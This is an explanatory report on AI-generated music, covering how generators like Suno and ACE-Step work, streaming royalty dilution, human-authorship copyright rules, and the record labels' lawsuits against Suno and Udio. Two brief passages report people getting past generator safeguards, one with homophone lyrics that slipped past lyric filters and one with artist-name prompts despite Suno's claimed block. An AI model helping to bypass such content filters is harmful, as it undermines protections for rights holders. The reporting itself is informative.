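# AI-Generated Music: Copyright, Artistic Value and the Displacement of Human Musicians

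## How AI songs are made, covered by copyright and paid for

In AI-generated music, a computer model produces the sound, usually from a short written description of the song. Systems that do this are called music generators. The two best known, Suno and Udio, come from American companies and reached a wide public in spring 2024. A user types a style and, optionally, lyrics, and about a minute later has a finished song with singing and accompaniment. *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2025 such songs made up more than 40% of a week's new releases on Spotify, the largest streaming service.

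Record companies and AI companies are in court over whether AI music generators could lawfully be trained on existing recordings, and it is unclear who, if anyone, owns the songs they generate. Critics and listeners disagree about whether human authorship is part of what makes music valuable. Musicians want to know whether AI music is taking their listeners and income.

In a fully AI-generated track, all the audio comes from a music generator, even if a person wrote the prompt. In an AI-assisted track, people used AI for part of the work, such as mixing or one instrument. The 40% figure covers only fully AI-generated tracks because it comes from a detector for those tracks.

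### How a music generator works

A second of digital audio consists of tens of thousands of numbers, called samples. Jukebox, a system from 2020, could produce whole songs with singing, but at low fidelity and after hours of computing. Compression made the later systems practical. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an encoder turns a recording into a much shorter sequence, the generator works only on such sequences, and a decoder turns them back into sound. In MusicGen, an openly released model for instrumental clips, the encoder turns each second of audio, or 32,000 samples, into 50 frames. Every frame becomes four tokens, which are code numbers with 2,048 possible values, so a second of music takes 200 tokens. A three-minute song would take 36,000 tokens, compared with 5.76 million samples.

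Models like MusicGen are trained to predict the next token in a real recording from the tokens before it and a description of the music. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token more probable. To make a new piece, the model starts from the user's prompt and picks one likely token after another, and the decoder turns the tokens into audio.

Diffusion models are trained to remove random noise that developers have added to compressed recordings. To generate music, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt and working on the whole excerpt at every step. Many recent song generators combine a language model, which sketches the song, with a diffusion model, which fills in the sound. In ACE-Step 1.5, the open system that *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) examines, the language model produces a structured plan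 and the diffusion model synthesises the audio, guided by the style description, the lyrics and, if the user supplies one, a reference recording for the timbre.

Suno and Udio have published neither their designs nor their training data, so how they work can only be inferred from systems like these. Secrecy about training data is common. Of the 105 entries in Modrzejewski and colleagues' comparison tables, 43 identify the data only as undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. The amount of data also varies widely. MusicGen's developers used about 20,000 hours of licensed music, while those of Qwen-Music, a song generator from 2026, report using more than five million hours and do not state where the music came from.

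A trained model contains parameters, not song files. It can still store a work it was trained on well enough to reproduce it closely, which researchers call memorisation. Few developers measure this. Independent researchers have found that memorisation increases as the training set shrinks, at least in one family of diffusion models. Others got past the lyric filters of commercial generators by replacing a song's words with different words that sound the same, and the generators still reproduced the memorised song.

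Wu and colleagues estimated that generating a song costs under two cents, because a subscription of about $100 a year to Suno or Udio allowed roughly 500 songs a month. Generating a song on Suno is still that cheap, but releasing one now costs more. *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*, from Music Business Worldwide, reports that since 3 September 2026 Suno's Pro plan ($8 to $10 a month) has included 20 downloads a month and its Premier plan ($24 to $30) 60, and that subscribers must use a download for each song they release. On either plan, a releasable song therefore costs 40 to 50 cents if the subscriber uses the whole allowance. In *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service*, Suno exempted Premier subscribers who work in Suno Studio, its production software. Open models such as ACE-Step run on a home graphics card and have no cap. Udio switched off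 downloads entirely.

### Two copyrights and two legal questions

A recorded song contains two works, each with its own copyright. The composition is the melody, harmony and words, and the sound recording is one particular performance, fixed on tape or in a file. The two often have different owners. *How Songwriters, Composers, and Performers Get Paid*, from the U.S. Copyright Office, explains that songwriters commonly assign their rights to a music publisher, while a record label commonly ends up in charge of licensing the recording. A singer who records a cover version uses only the composition, so she owes a royalty to the songwriter but not to the original performers.

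Under section 114(b) of the U.S. Code's *Scope of exclusive rights in sound recordings*, the owner of the right in a recording can stop others from duplicating or remixing its actual sounds. The right does not cover a new recording that someone makes independently, even if its sounds "imitate or simulate" the protected ones. The University of Oregon's textbook chapter *Sound Recordings* traces this rule to the 1971 statute that first gave recordings federal protection. According to the legislative history reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, imitation is not infringement even when one performer deliberately copies another as exactly as possible.

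Section 114(b) gives AI music companies considerable freedom to imitate recordings. A generated track with a famous band's guitar tone and a voice much like the singer's does not infringe the recording copyright merely because it sounds similar. If the track also borrows the tune or the words, the owner of the composition may have a claim, because the section concerns only recordings. The hard case is a model that has memorised a recording and returns something very close to it. The AI company can argue that the output is a new recording of other sounds. The label can answer that the statute also covers copies that "indirectly recapture" the original, and that copying through a model's parameters is indirect.

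Section 114(b) does not, however, exempt the copies a company makes to train a model, because those copies contain the actual recorded sounds. This helps explain why the record companies' lawsuits against Suno and Udio centre on training.

AI companies and the owners of older music dispute whether training infringes copyright. In the United States, the companies' main defence is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors, which Brooklyn Law School's *Music Copyright in the Gen AI Age* applies to music generators: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for the original. Under the market factor, an output that copies a song can compete with it. The broader theory of market dilution holds that AI output harms the market for the training works by flooding it with competing songs,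 even if none of them copies anything. A court that accepts this theory will want to know how many listeners AI music takes from those works.

Whether anyone owns an AI-generated song is a separate question from whether the training was lawful, and it can arise without a lawsuit. US copyright law protects only what a human created (the human authorship rule), so ownership depends on what the user contributed. A company can license every recording it trains on and still produce songs that nobody owns. Similarly, a court can find the training unlawful without deciding who owns a particular song.

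### From the distributor to the royalty pool

Spotify and Apple Music accept songs only through approved distributors, which format the files, deliver them to the services and collect the royalties. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of the music by volume reaches the services through channels other than the major labels. Among distributors, DistroKid charges $24.99 a year and takes no share of royalties, CD Baby charges $9.99 a track and takes 9%, and RouteNote charges nothing up front and takes 15%. Before Suno's download cap, a person could generate 6,000 songs in a year and distribute them all for about $126, or two cents each.

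A song's streaming income depends on a shared pot of money called the royalty pool. Spotify assigns roughly two-thirds of its music revenue to royalties, with about four-fifths of that going to recordings and one-fifth to compositions. It then divides the money among rights holders according to their share of the month's plays in each country. No large streaming service pays a fixed rate per play. ABC News's *You use Spotify to listen to music* gives the example of a subscriber whose monthly fee leaves $7 for rights holders. If she plays just one song once that month, the play is worth $7, but if she makes 700 plays, each is worth a cent. The money goes first to the label or distributor, and the musician's contract determines how much the musician receives.

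Under Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility* policy, in force since April 2024, a track earns a share of the recording pool only if it has had at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months, from a minimum number of different listeners that the company does not disclose. The pool stays the same size because Spotify redistributes the money from ineligible tracks, some $40 million a year by its own figures, to those that qualify. The policy does not change how composition royalties are paid.

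The threshold and the download cap together change the economics of releasing songs in bulk. Wu and colleagues estimate that 6,000 plays a month earn about $200 a year, or a little under 0.3 cents a play. At that rate, a track that just reaches 1,000 plays earns about $2.80. If songs cost two cents each, that pays for about 130 of them, so a bulk producer could afford many failures for every modest success. If they cost 40 to 50 cents each, it pays for about six.

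### What AI plays do to a musician's income

Let R be the recording pool for a month, N the number of plays that count towards it, and h the number of those plays that belong to one artist. Her recordings earn

R × h / N.

Suppose the pool is $1,000,000 and the artist has 1 million of the service's 200 million plays. AI music could add 6 million plays while listeners still play as much human-made music as before, or it could replace 3% of all existing plays, including 3% of hers.

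| | Artist's plays | All plays | Artist's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI music | 1,000,000 | 200,000,000 | $5,000 |
| AI adds 6 million plays | 1,000,000 | 206,000,000 | $4,854 |
| AI takes 3% of existing plays | 970,000 | 200,000,000 | $4,850 |

In the middle row, she keeps all her listeners but earns $146 less. The $4 difference between the two AI rows comes only from the round numbers, since 6 million is 2.9% of 206 million rather than 3%. If AI music gets a share s of all plays, her earnings fall to (1 − s) times what they were, whether those plays are new or taken from human musicians. Royalty statements alone therefore cannot show whether listeners have switched to AI. Wu and colleagues estimate that AI tracks drew roughly 0.3% of Spotify payouts in early 2026, about a tenth of the share in this example. At 0.3%, she would lose $15.

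This result assumes that the pool is fixed. If people who play AI songs bring in new subscription money, R grows too. In the middle row, a 3% larger pool of $1,030,000 would bring her payment back to exactly $5,000. AI companies therefore have an argument if they can show that their songs attract subscribers who wouldn't otherwise have joined. An existing subscriber who plays more music for the same flat fee adds to N but not to R.

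The bottom row also spreads the loss evenly over all artists, but listeners are unlikely to replace all kinds of music equally. Suppose all 6 million lost plays come from musicians who make quiet piano music for studying and had 30 million plays between them. On average, they lose a fifth of their plays and a fifth of their income from the service. A rock band on the same service loses nothing, because neither its plays nor the total has changed. If AI plays are added to existing ones instead of replacing them, the pianists and the band both lose 2.9%. A small average loss can therefore include a severe loss for musicians whose work is easy to replace.

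The 1,000-play threshold also affects N. If 6 million plays of AI songs are spread over 10,000 tracks and none of them reaches 1,000 plays in a year, those plays never enter the recording pool and the artist loses no money. If the same plays go to 100 popular tracks, they all count. The number of plays on AI tracks above the threshold is therefore a better guide to the harm than the number of AI songs uploaded.

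AI music can displace human musicians by four routes. One is lost listening, where people play AI songs in place of human-made ones they would otherwise have chosen. Economists call this substitution. The musician may lose ticket sales as well as royalties, since a listener who never finds her will not buy a ticket to her concert. Another route is royalty dilution, the fall in her share of the royalty pool when other tracks gain plays, whether or not she loses any listeners.

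Streaming fraudsters upload tracks, have bots play them and collect the royalties. Cheap AI songs make it easy to supply the bots with many tracks. Spotify pays nothing for the artificial plays it detects, but those it misses increase N just as real plays would.

Musicians can also lose commissions to AI, and these are paid outside the streaming pool. A film-maker, advertiser or games company that wants an existing song must negotiate one licence for the composition and another for the recording, and the U.S. Copyright Office notes that no compulsory licence sets the price of either. Others hire a composer to write something new. A company that generates its background music with AI does neither, and the fee a musician would have earned does not appear in streaming figures.

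## Who owns a song made from a prompt

Under US law, a person who types a description into Suno and gets back a finished song probably owns no copyright in the music, because copyright requires a human author. The leading case on how this rule applies to AI concerns a picture, but the same statute covers songs.

### Thaler v. Perlmutter

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler built an AI system he called the Creativity Machine. In May 2019 he applied to the Copyright Office to register one of its images, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Office refused because no human had made the work. Thaler sued and lost, first in a federal district court in 2023 and then in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit on 18 March 2025.

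The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett (2025), writing for the appeals court in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, inferred the meaning from the Act's other provisions. An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, so an author must be able to hold property. Protection generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When an author dies, certain rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren. A transfer of copyright needs a signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. The Act mentions machines only as tools, which their owners maintain and repair.

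Millett acknowledged that none of these provisions settles the matter alone. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women wrote books whose copyrights they could not legally own. But she argued that the provisions make sense together only if authors are human. The Copyright Office had also discussed computer authorship in 1966 and written a human-origin requirement into its rules in 1973, so the court inferred that Congress adopted the Office's meaning when it used "author" again in 1976.

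Thaler pointed out that companies can be authors too, since the work-made-for-hire provision treats a business as the author of what its employees write. The district court answered that the provision applies only if a copyright exists, and the machine's picture never had one. The same reasoning limits what a music service can promise in its terms of use. A company can give subscribers all its rights in their songs, but if a melody has no author, the company has no copyright in it to give.

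The appeal court based its decision only on the Copyright Act. It declined to decide the Copyright Office's other argument, that the Constitution requires a human author because it lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "Authors". Congress could therefore try to extend copyright to machine-made works by amending the Act, though a court might then have to rule on the constitutional argument.

Because Thaler had named the machine as sole author, the courts did not decide whether someone who uses an AI system can be the author of its output. He first claimed in the district court that he had instructed and directed the machine, but this contradicted what he had told the Office, and the judge held that he had waived the argument. The appeal court left the argument open to others. *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), written for the US government, quotes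 the appeal court's description of the author of an AI-assisted work as "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Both the developer and the user of a music generator fit that description, but the passage does not specify how much either must contribute.

Thaler then asked the Supreme Court to take the case. His lawyer Abbott's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked whether AI output can have copyright without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The Court refused to hear the appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (IPWatchdog, 2026) reported that both sides of the authorship debate had wanted the justices to clarify the rule. The refusal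 leaves the D.C. Circuit's decision in place but is not a ruling on the merits, so courts in other parts of the country do not have to follow that decision.

Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomed the result but expected it to have little practical effect. That seems right for music, because few people who release AI songs want to credit the software as author, and most can avoid Thaler's problem by naming themselves.

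### Why the Copyright Office rejects prompts alone

A user who names herself as a song's author still has to show that she contributed enough to count as one. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not make the user an author.

The Office drew on cases about commissioned work. Copyright protects expression, such as a particular melody, but not ideas, such as a slow ballad about a lost dog. A charity that commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions did not become an author. But in a dispute over maps, the customer was the author, because he had directed the printer in such detail that only simple transcription remained. To count as an author, the person giving instructions must decide the expression herself and leave only its mechanical execution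 to someone else.

An AI system does much more than mechanically carry out a prompt. To show this, the U.S. Copyright Office asked an image generator for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified lighting, weather and camera settings, but not the cat's breed, pose or expression. The system chose those and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat the second time.

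Music prompts leave even more unspecified. A prompt can give a genre, a tempo and a mood, but an ordinary one contains none of the pitches and durations that make up a melody. Udio told users in its guide that the same text describes an infinite number of possible tracks. Universal Music Group, the largest record company, compared the user to a person who asks a musician friend for "a pretty love song" and then pretends to own a share of it. The Office considered the user's control even weaker when a system rewrites the prompt internally. In ACE-Step 1.5, a language model similarly turns the user's description into a plan for the song.

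Some commenters argued that repeatedly revising a prompt should count toward authorship, because a user who revises until the output matches what she had in mind is like a painter who keeps reworking a canvas. The Office replied that each revision is like another roll of the dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. It also did not accept choosing the final output as authorship. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, compared that choice to looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset in a gallery and finding one, which does not make the visitor its painter.

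Artists who work with chance are harder to distinguish from AI users. Jackson Pollock did not control exactly where his paint landed, and a photographer who leaves a camera in the forest does not control when an animal walks past, yet both can have copyright. The Copyright Office answered that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the movements of his own body, while the photographer chose the angle, location and exposure. This distinguishes them convincingly from a user who writes a one-line prompt, but less convincingly from one who dictates the chords, the length of each section and the phrasing of the vocals. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a user should be the author if her instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her original conception.

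The Office accepted that better tools could change its conclusion. Judges may also disagree with that conclusion, since Millett's opinion states that courts exercise independent judgment about what a statute means.

People can own what they add by means other than prompting. Someone who feeds her own work into an AI system owns whatever part of it remains perceptible in the output. The US Copyright Office registered *Rose Enigma*, an image made from an artist's hand-drawn illustration, but the registration covered only the drawing that was still visible and excluded the realistic lips, lighting and shadows that the AI system had added. The Office also accepts copyright in human edits that are original enough and in a creative selection and arrangement of AI material, as it did for a comic book with AI-generated pictures.

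An artist does not lose her copyright by using AI as a tool. In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office registered a recording by the country singer Randy Travis, who has limited speech after a stroke. Another singer, James Dupré, performed the song, and an AI model converted his voice into Travis's while keeping Dupré's phrasing and dynamics. The Office treated the model as a tool for producing the sound that Travis and his team wanted.

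### Two lawsuits over prompting

*Allen v. Perlmutter*, filed in a Colorado federal court in September 2024, raises the question that Thaler had waived. Jason Allen claims to be the author of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with the AI system Midjourney through a long series of prompts. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* records that he asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on 25 August 2025. His latest listed filing, a response to the government's motion, dates from 16 January 2026, and the project lists no ruling. If Allen wins, songwriters who use many prompts could use his argument to claim the melody and the recording. If he loses, they will have to rely on the parts they made themselves.

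A dispute over an internet meme involves much less prompting. NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) reports, from court records, that a young Indonesian known as Noxa created the character Tung Tung Sahur in 15 minutes with seven prompts. The character appears in *Steal a Brainrot*, a popular Roblox game. Spyder Games, one of the companies behind the game, sued Mementum, which represents the creators of several such characters. According to GamesBeat's *The battle over Tung Tung Tung Sahur is testing the limits of copyright and trademark law*, Spyder argues that Mementum cannot meet the human authorship requirement, and Mementum disputes this.

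The court may never decide that point, because Mementum is also pursuing a trademark claim. WNYC quotes an opposing lawyer who thinks Mementum chose trademark because it would lose on copyright. Mementum's side called the choice strategic and said it preserved the company's rights to bring claims abroad. Musicians could try the same approach, since the name of an AI act can be a trademark even if nobody owns its melodies.

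### One song, layer by layer

Suppose a songwriter writes her own lyrics, much as the poet behind the AI singer Xania Monet does. She enters them into a music generator with a short description of the style, generates forty versions and keeps one. She then replaces the AI voice in the chorus with her own and rearranges the sections. Under the Office's principles, the copyright status of most of the resulting song is fairly clear, though a court could disagree.

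| Layer | Does she own it? | What a rival may do without her permission |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | Yes | Write about the same subject in other words |
| Style prompt | Perhaps as a text, but this gives her no right in the music | Ask a generator for the same style |
| Melody and harmony | No | Record the tune with new words |
| AI voice and instruments | No | Sample the instrumental passages |
| Choice of one version from forty | No | Choose and use the same music |
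| Her singing in the chorus | Yes, as a sound recording | Sing the same tune with new words |
| Order of the sections | Only if the editing is creative enough | Put the AI-generated parts in a different order |

For a songwriter who writes her own lyrics and generates the music from a prompt, the lyrics give the most useful protection. She wrote them and anyone can hear them in the output, so she owns them even where an AI voice sings them. Someone who uploads the whole track under another name copies her words along with the unowned music, so she could act against ordinary piracy. But she could not stop someone from removing the vocals with software and using the AI-generated backing in an advertisement.

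She owns only the words of the composition, so another singer could set new lyrics to the tune and release the result without paying her. She would not gain rights in the tune by generating four hundred versions instead of forty, but she would by writing the melody herself. If she hummed her own melody into a generator that accepts audio, and it was still recognisable in the output, she would own it in the same way as the artist owns the visible drawing in *Rose Enigma*.

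A singer who records a chorus with an AI-generated melody owns the recording of her human performance, though others are free to imitate her delivery. The melody came from the generator, but if she changed it substantially as she sang, she may own the changes.

Her claim to the editing is the least certain. The Copyright Office generally refuses to register an arrangement of only two or three elements, so moving the bridge would probably not be enough. She would have a stronger claim if she cut several versions into many short pieces and built a new structure from them, but she would still own only the arrangement, not the pieces.

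To register a song made partly with AI, a songwriter must disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount and describe her own contribution. The registration covers only that contribution. Her copyright exists without registration, but she generally needs to apply to register it before she can sue in the United States.

Ownership also affects some of the royalties. US law has a blanket licence for compositions on streaming services, and the Mechanical Licensing Collective distributes the money. The Office told the collective that musical works without human authorship do not qualify for this licence. No one can therefore validly claim those payments for a song with a machine-made tune and no human words, but her lyrics give her a basis for a claim. The human authorship rule has not stopped AI tracks from earning money from the separate pool for recordings.

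### How other countries treat the same song

The UK protects works with no human author for 50 years from their making. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines the author of such a work as the person who makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". For an AI song, that could be the user who entered the prompt or the company that built the generator. The UK Intellectual Property Office found in 2022 that no court had yet applied the provision to AI. It considered removing the rule but kept it because the effects of removal were unclear. The government reopened the subject in a consultation in December 2024, and the rule was still in force in January 2025. Hong Kong, India and New Zealand have similar provisions that expressly include musical works.

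A Chinese court has reached the opposite conclusion from the US Copyright Office about prompting. In *Li v. Liu* (November 2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that a man owned an image he had made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. He had used more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result, and the court found that the picture reflected his intellectual achievement and personal expression. The decision does not bind other Chinese courts. If they follow its reasoning, a musician who refined her prompts at length could own the resulting melody in China, while anyone could use it in the United States.

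Japan's 2024 guidelines stand between the two. Their factors for deciding whether a work has copyright include the number of generation attempts, the user's selection among outputs, the content of the prompts and any later human changes. South Korea's guidance resembles the American position, since a person who edits AI output owns only the edited parts. European Union member states largely agreed in 2024 that AI-generated content can have copyright only if the human input was significant.

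Canadian law on AI authorship is unsettled. A parliamentary committee recommended clearer rules, but Parliament had not acted as of January 2025. A court challenge to the Canadian registration of an AI-generated work may now provide an answer. Copyhype (2026) reported in July that the association for Canadian music publishers had intervened in the case. The US Copyright Office had already refused to register the same work. The publishers argue that only humans can be authors. They have a direct interest in the outcome because they earn their money from compositions and would face many more copyrighted ones if machines or their operators qualified as authors.

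### Should AI songs have owners?

Supporters of protection argue that copyright encourages people to make new works, whatever tools they use. Boomy, an AI music company, and the publisher Peer Music jointly told the U.S. Copyright Office that limiting the kinds of output the law encourages does not serve copyright's constitutional purpose. Opponents reply that software needs no encouragement and that its developers already have patents, trade secrets and copyright in their code. The AI company Hugging Face told the Office that hope of owning model outputs drives very little or no innovation in generative AI.

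The incentive argument for copyright is weak for AI music. Copyright lets authors recover the expense of making something that others can copy cheaply, but a song that costs less than a dollar to generate leaves little expense to recover. Fully AI-generated tracks also became a large share of Spotify's new releases while the Copyright Office was refusing copyright in machine-made music, which suggests that people will release these tracks without protection. This evidence is not conclusive, because many uploaders may believe that they own their songs. A person who spends months refining and promoting one track also has costs beyond the price of generation.

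Someone who works hard on her prompts may feel that she deserves something for the effort. But in *Feist v. Rural*, the US Supreme Court held that effort alone earns no one a copyright and that a slight amount of creativity is enough. The results can look unfair. A holiday snapshot that took a second can be protected for the photographer's life plus 70 years, while a melody that emerged after weeks of prompting has no protection. Yet rewarding effort would not settle who wrote the melody either, because the user worked on the prompts and the generator determined the notes.

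Record companies and musicians worry more about the volume of AI songs. The Office shared their concern that large numbers of AI works could crowd out human ones and reduce musicians' incomes, and it thought legal protection for AI works would make this worse. Ownership could also lead to legal threats. A subscriber who generated thousands of songs and owned every melody could threaten to sue any human songwriter who later wrote something similar. The songwriter could defend herself by showing that she wrote her tune independently, but she might need a lawyer to do it.

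However, leaving AI songs unowned does not protect musicians from competition, and may even increase it. A film-maker can use an unowned tune without paying a composer, and one commenter warned the Office that cheap AI content in the public domain would sweep American artists away. Listeners and amateur musicians also benefit, because they can remix or re-record the music as they like. Denying copyright removes one reward for producing AI songs in bulk, but the producer can still collect streaming royalties, which are probably a stronger motive.

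The human authorship rule also gives people a reason to exaggerate their part in a song. Thaler lost after stating that a machine had made his picture. The Office relies largely on what applicants disclose, so a less candid applicant could claim to have written a melody that came from Suno. A detector may identify AI-generated audio, but it cannot establish who wrote the lyrics or whether the user supplied the tune. A lawsuit can reveal more about how a song was made. The account of Noxa's seven prompts and 15 minutes of work comes from court records, and a songwriter who sued over an AI-assisted track could have to produce her drafts and prompt history.

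Some commenters would avoid these questions by changing the law. Abbott, Thaler's lawyer, suggested presuming that the owner of an AI system is the author of whatever it generates. This rule would be simple to apply, but it could make Suno the presumed owner of its users' songs. Others proposed a separate right with a shorter term than copyright. The Office recommended neither, because it saw no need for a further incentive and expected that any statute would leave the same questions about human contribution to be decided case by case.

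## The record companies' lawsuits against Suno and Udio

No American court has decided whether a company may train a music generator on recordings without permission. The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York on 24 June 2024, accusing both of doing this. According to Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*, the record companies asked for injunctions against further unlicensed training and $150,000 for each recording infringed. Warner has since made licensing deals with both Suno and Udio, and Universal has made one with Udio. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and Sony is still suing Udio.

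### Near-copies as evidence

In 2024 the labels did not know what either company had trained on, so they tried to infer it from the songs their services generated. They gave Suno the lyrics of a famous recording with a prompt describing its decade, genre and singer, then compared the resulting melody with the original. UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the current complaint against Suno, lists the results. Given the lyrics of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", Suno produced 29 songs in its style. One has the rhythm of Berry's chorus and the same melodic shape on "go Johnny, go, go". In another, the first two lines differ from his only in two small rhythmic details and a switch between major and minor. Ten other outputs resemble "Rock Around the Clock", and six contain parts of B.B. King's "The Thrill Is Gone".

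The labels use the similarities between these songs and their recordings only to show that Suno copied the recordings for training. They do not claim that the songs themselves infringe, because they own recordings, and the law lets others imitate a recording's sound. They may add that claim if discovery, when each side hands over its documents, shows that any of the songs reproduce the actual sounds of the recordings.

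"Johnny B. Goode" is weaker evidence than it looks. In its answer to the original complaint, Suno (2024) pointed out that Spotify has hundreds of recordings of the song, so a model could have learned the tune without Universal's version. Two music publishers outside the case own the composition. Law360 reports that Udio raised the same objection about "My Way", one of the examples in the complaint against it.

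A Suno song called "Rains of Castamere" opens with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, a short identifying sound that he puts on his recordings, although the user's prompt did not mention him. This example is harder to explain by covers, because a band covering one of his songs would have little reason to copy the tag.

The tests are weaker evidence of how often Suno's ordinary users get near-copies. The labels supplied the lyrics, which Suno says breaks its terms of service, and they say their method "sometimes reveals" the training recordings. Estimating a rate of memorisation from the 29 successes would also require the number of failures. Still, the prompts cast doubt on Suno's safeguards. Suno told the court that it had designed its tool not to process requests naming an artist, yet the labels got their results with prompts that included "jerry lee lewis" and "disco abba pop".

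### Suno's defence: nobody owns a style

Suno and Udio's answers to the lawsuits in August 2024 largely ended the argument over whether they had copied the labels' music. Suno wrote that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, and that the labels' recordings were presumably among the tens of millions it had used. Since then, the dispute has been about whether the copying was lawful.

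Suno's defence starts from the principle that nobody can own a genre. The company says its model contains statistical information about how styles work, such as how drum beats differ between country and hip-hop, and uses it to make new songs. Suno argues that if those songs are lawful, the copies it made along the way are fair use, because the public never hears them. Google scanned whole libraries to build a searchable index of books, and an appeals court allowed it. In *Sega v. Accolade*, a games company copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. It then sold them in competition with Sega's, and the court allowed that too. Suno told the judge that no American court had ruled the other way on copying of this kind.

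Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, wrote that "learning is not infringing" in a blog post quoted in Axios' *AI music startup Suno hits back at record labels* (2024). He compared the model to a child who listens to rock and then writes rock songs. Udio similarly said it had mined recordings for patterns so that people could make their own creations, according to Silicon Republic's *Suno and Udio argue training AI on copyrighted music is 'fair use'*.

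Unlike a child listening to a record, Suno had to make copies, downloading and encoding millions of recordings before its model could learn anything. The labels also argue that fair use exists to help people build on each other's work, and that a machine's imitations do not serve that purpose.

*Sega* is a better precedent for Suno, but it may not fit music. Accolade copied code to find a console's technical requirements, and Suno can say that it copied recordings to find the features of styles. Copyright protects neither. The labels answer that Suno wanted the expression itself, because that makes its songs convincing. The near-copies matter here too, as evidence of what the model learned. Suno's comparison holds up well if the model learned only general patterns, such as the usual chords of a blues, but it is weaker if the model memorised Chuck Berry's melodies, because those are more than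 his style.

Suno also accuses the labels of using copyright to avoid competition. It says they control well over 75% of the recordings Americans tend to listen to, and notes that musicians' organisations fought recorded music in the 1930s, synthesisers in the 1960s and drum machines in the 1980s. These examples are a good reason to be wary of predictions of ruin, but they are less relevant to fair use, because building a drum machine didn't require copying millions of records. Suno also uses the accusation as a separate defence, copyright misuse, alleging that the labels pressed their licensees to avoid AI altogether. If it proves misuse, the labels cannot enforce the copyrights concerned until the misuse ends.

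### The claim about YouTube

In September 2025 the labels accused Suno of taking much of its training music from YouTube by "stream ripping", or saving a permanent copy of something a site only streams. Music Business Worldwide (2025) linked the timing to a settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by book authors against the maker of the chatbot Claude. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reports that Judge William Alsup found the training to be fair use but let the claims over pirated books proceed toward trial. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. Other copyright owners learned from the case to ask how an AI company had obtained its copies as well as what it did with them.

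Every YouTube video has a page address, which the viewer sees, and a separate address for the media file, which YouTube encrypts with a regularly changing algorithm called a rolling cipher. The labels say that Suno got past the cipher with two free programs, YT-DL and YT-DLP. In its latest answer, Suno (2026) admitted that YT-DLP was the tool used to obtain YouTube audio for training, but denied that this was illegal.

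The labels rely on section 1201(a) of US copyright law, which prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a work but does not cover measures that only prevent copying. Suno argues that the section does not apply to YouTube's cipher because anyone can watch YouTube for free. The labels answer that watching a video does not give the viewer access to the file.

Two judges have let such claims go ahead. Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled in Sony's case against Udio on 15 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026), and Judge F. Dennis Saylor ruled in the Suno case on 18 August. Saylor decided only that the claim was plausible. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* quotes him as saying that a final decision needs evidence about how the cipher and the tools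 work. He thought it possible that the tools reach the files by authorised means.

The labels argue that fair use does not excuse circumvention. If they are right, they could win this claim even if the training was fair use. They would win much less money, though, because the maximum is $2,500 for each act of circumvention, compared with $150,000 for each infringed work. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026) suggests that the claim may also help the labels defeat the fair use defence itself. *Bartz* gives some support for this, but that case involved books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, while the labels put many of their recordings on YouTube themselves.

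### Sixty thousand more recordings

The original case against Suno covers 560 recordings. Once the labels had access to Suno's training data, they used an audio-fingerprinting service, Audible Magic, to look for more and found 61,026. Judge Saylor refused to let the labels add them. He wrote that they would complicate and delay the case and that Suno was entitled to a timely decision on fair use, but he noted that the labels could sue separately.

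Universal and Sony labels filed a second suit against Suno on 18 September 2026. *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (PayAuthors, 2026), from a website that tracks copyright cases against AI companies, puts the number of recordings in the new suit at 60,202. The labels repeat their earlier claims about training and YouTube. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that they also accuse Suno of finding a roundabout way to train its new v6 models on unlicensed music. If they can prove this, Suno could not treat the dispute as being only about its older models.

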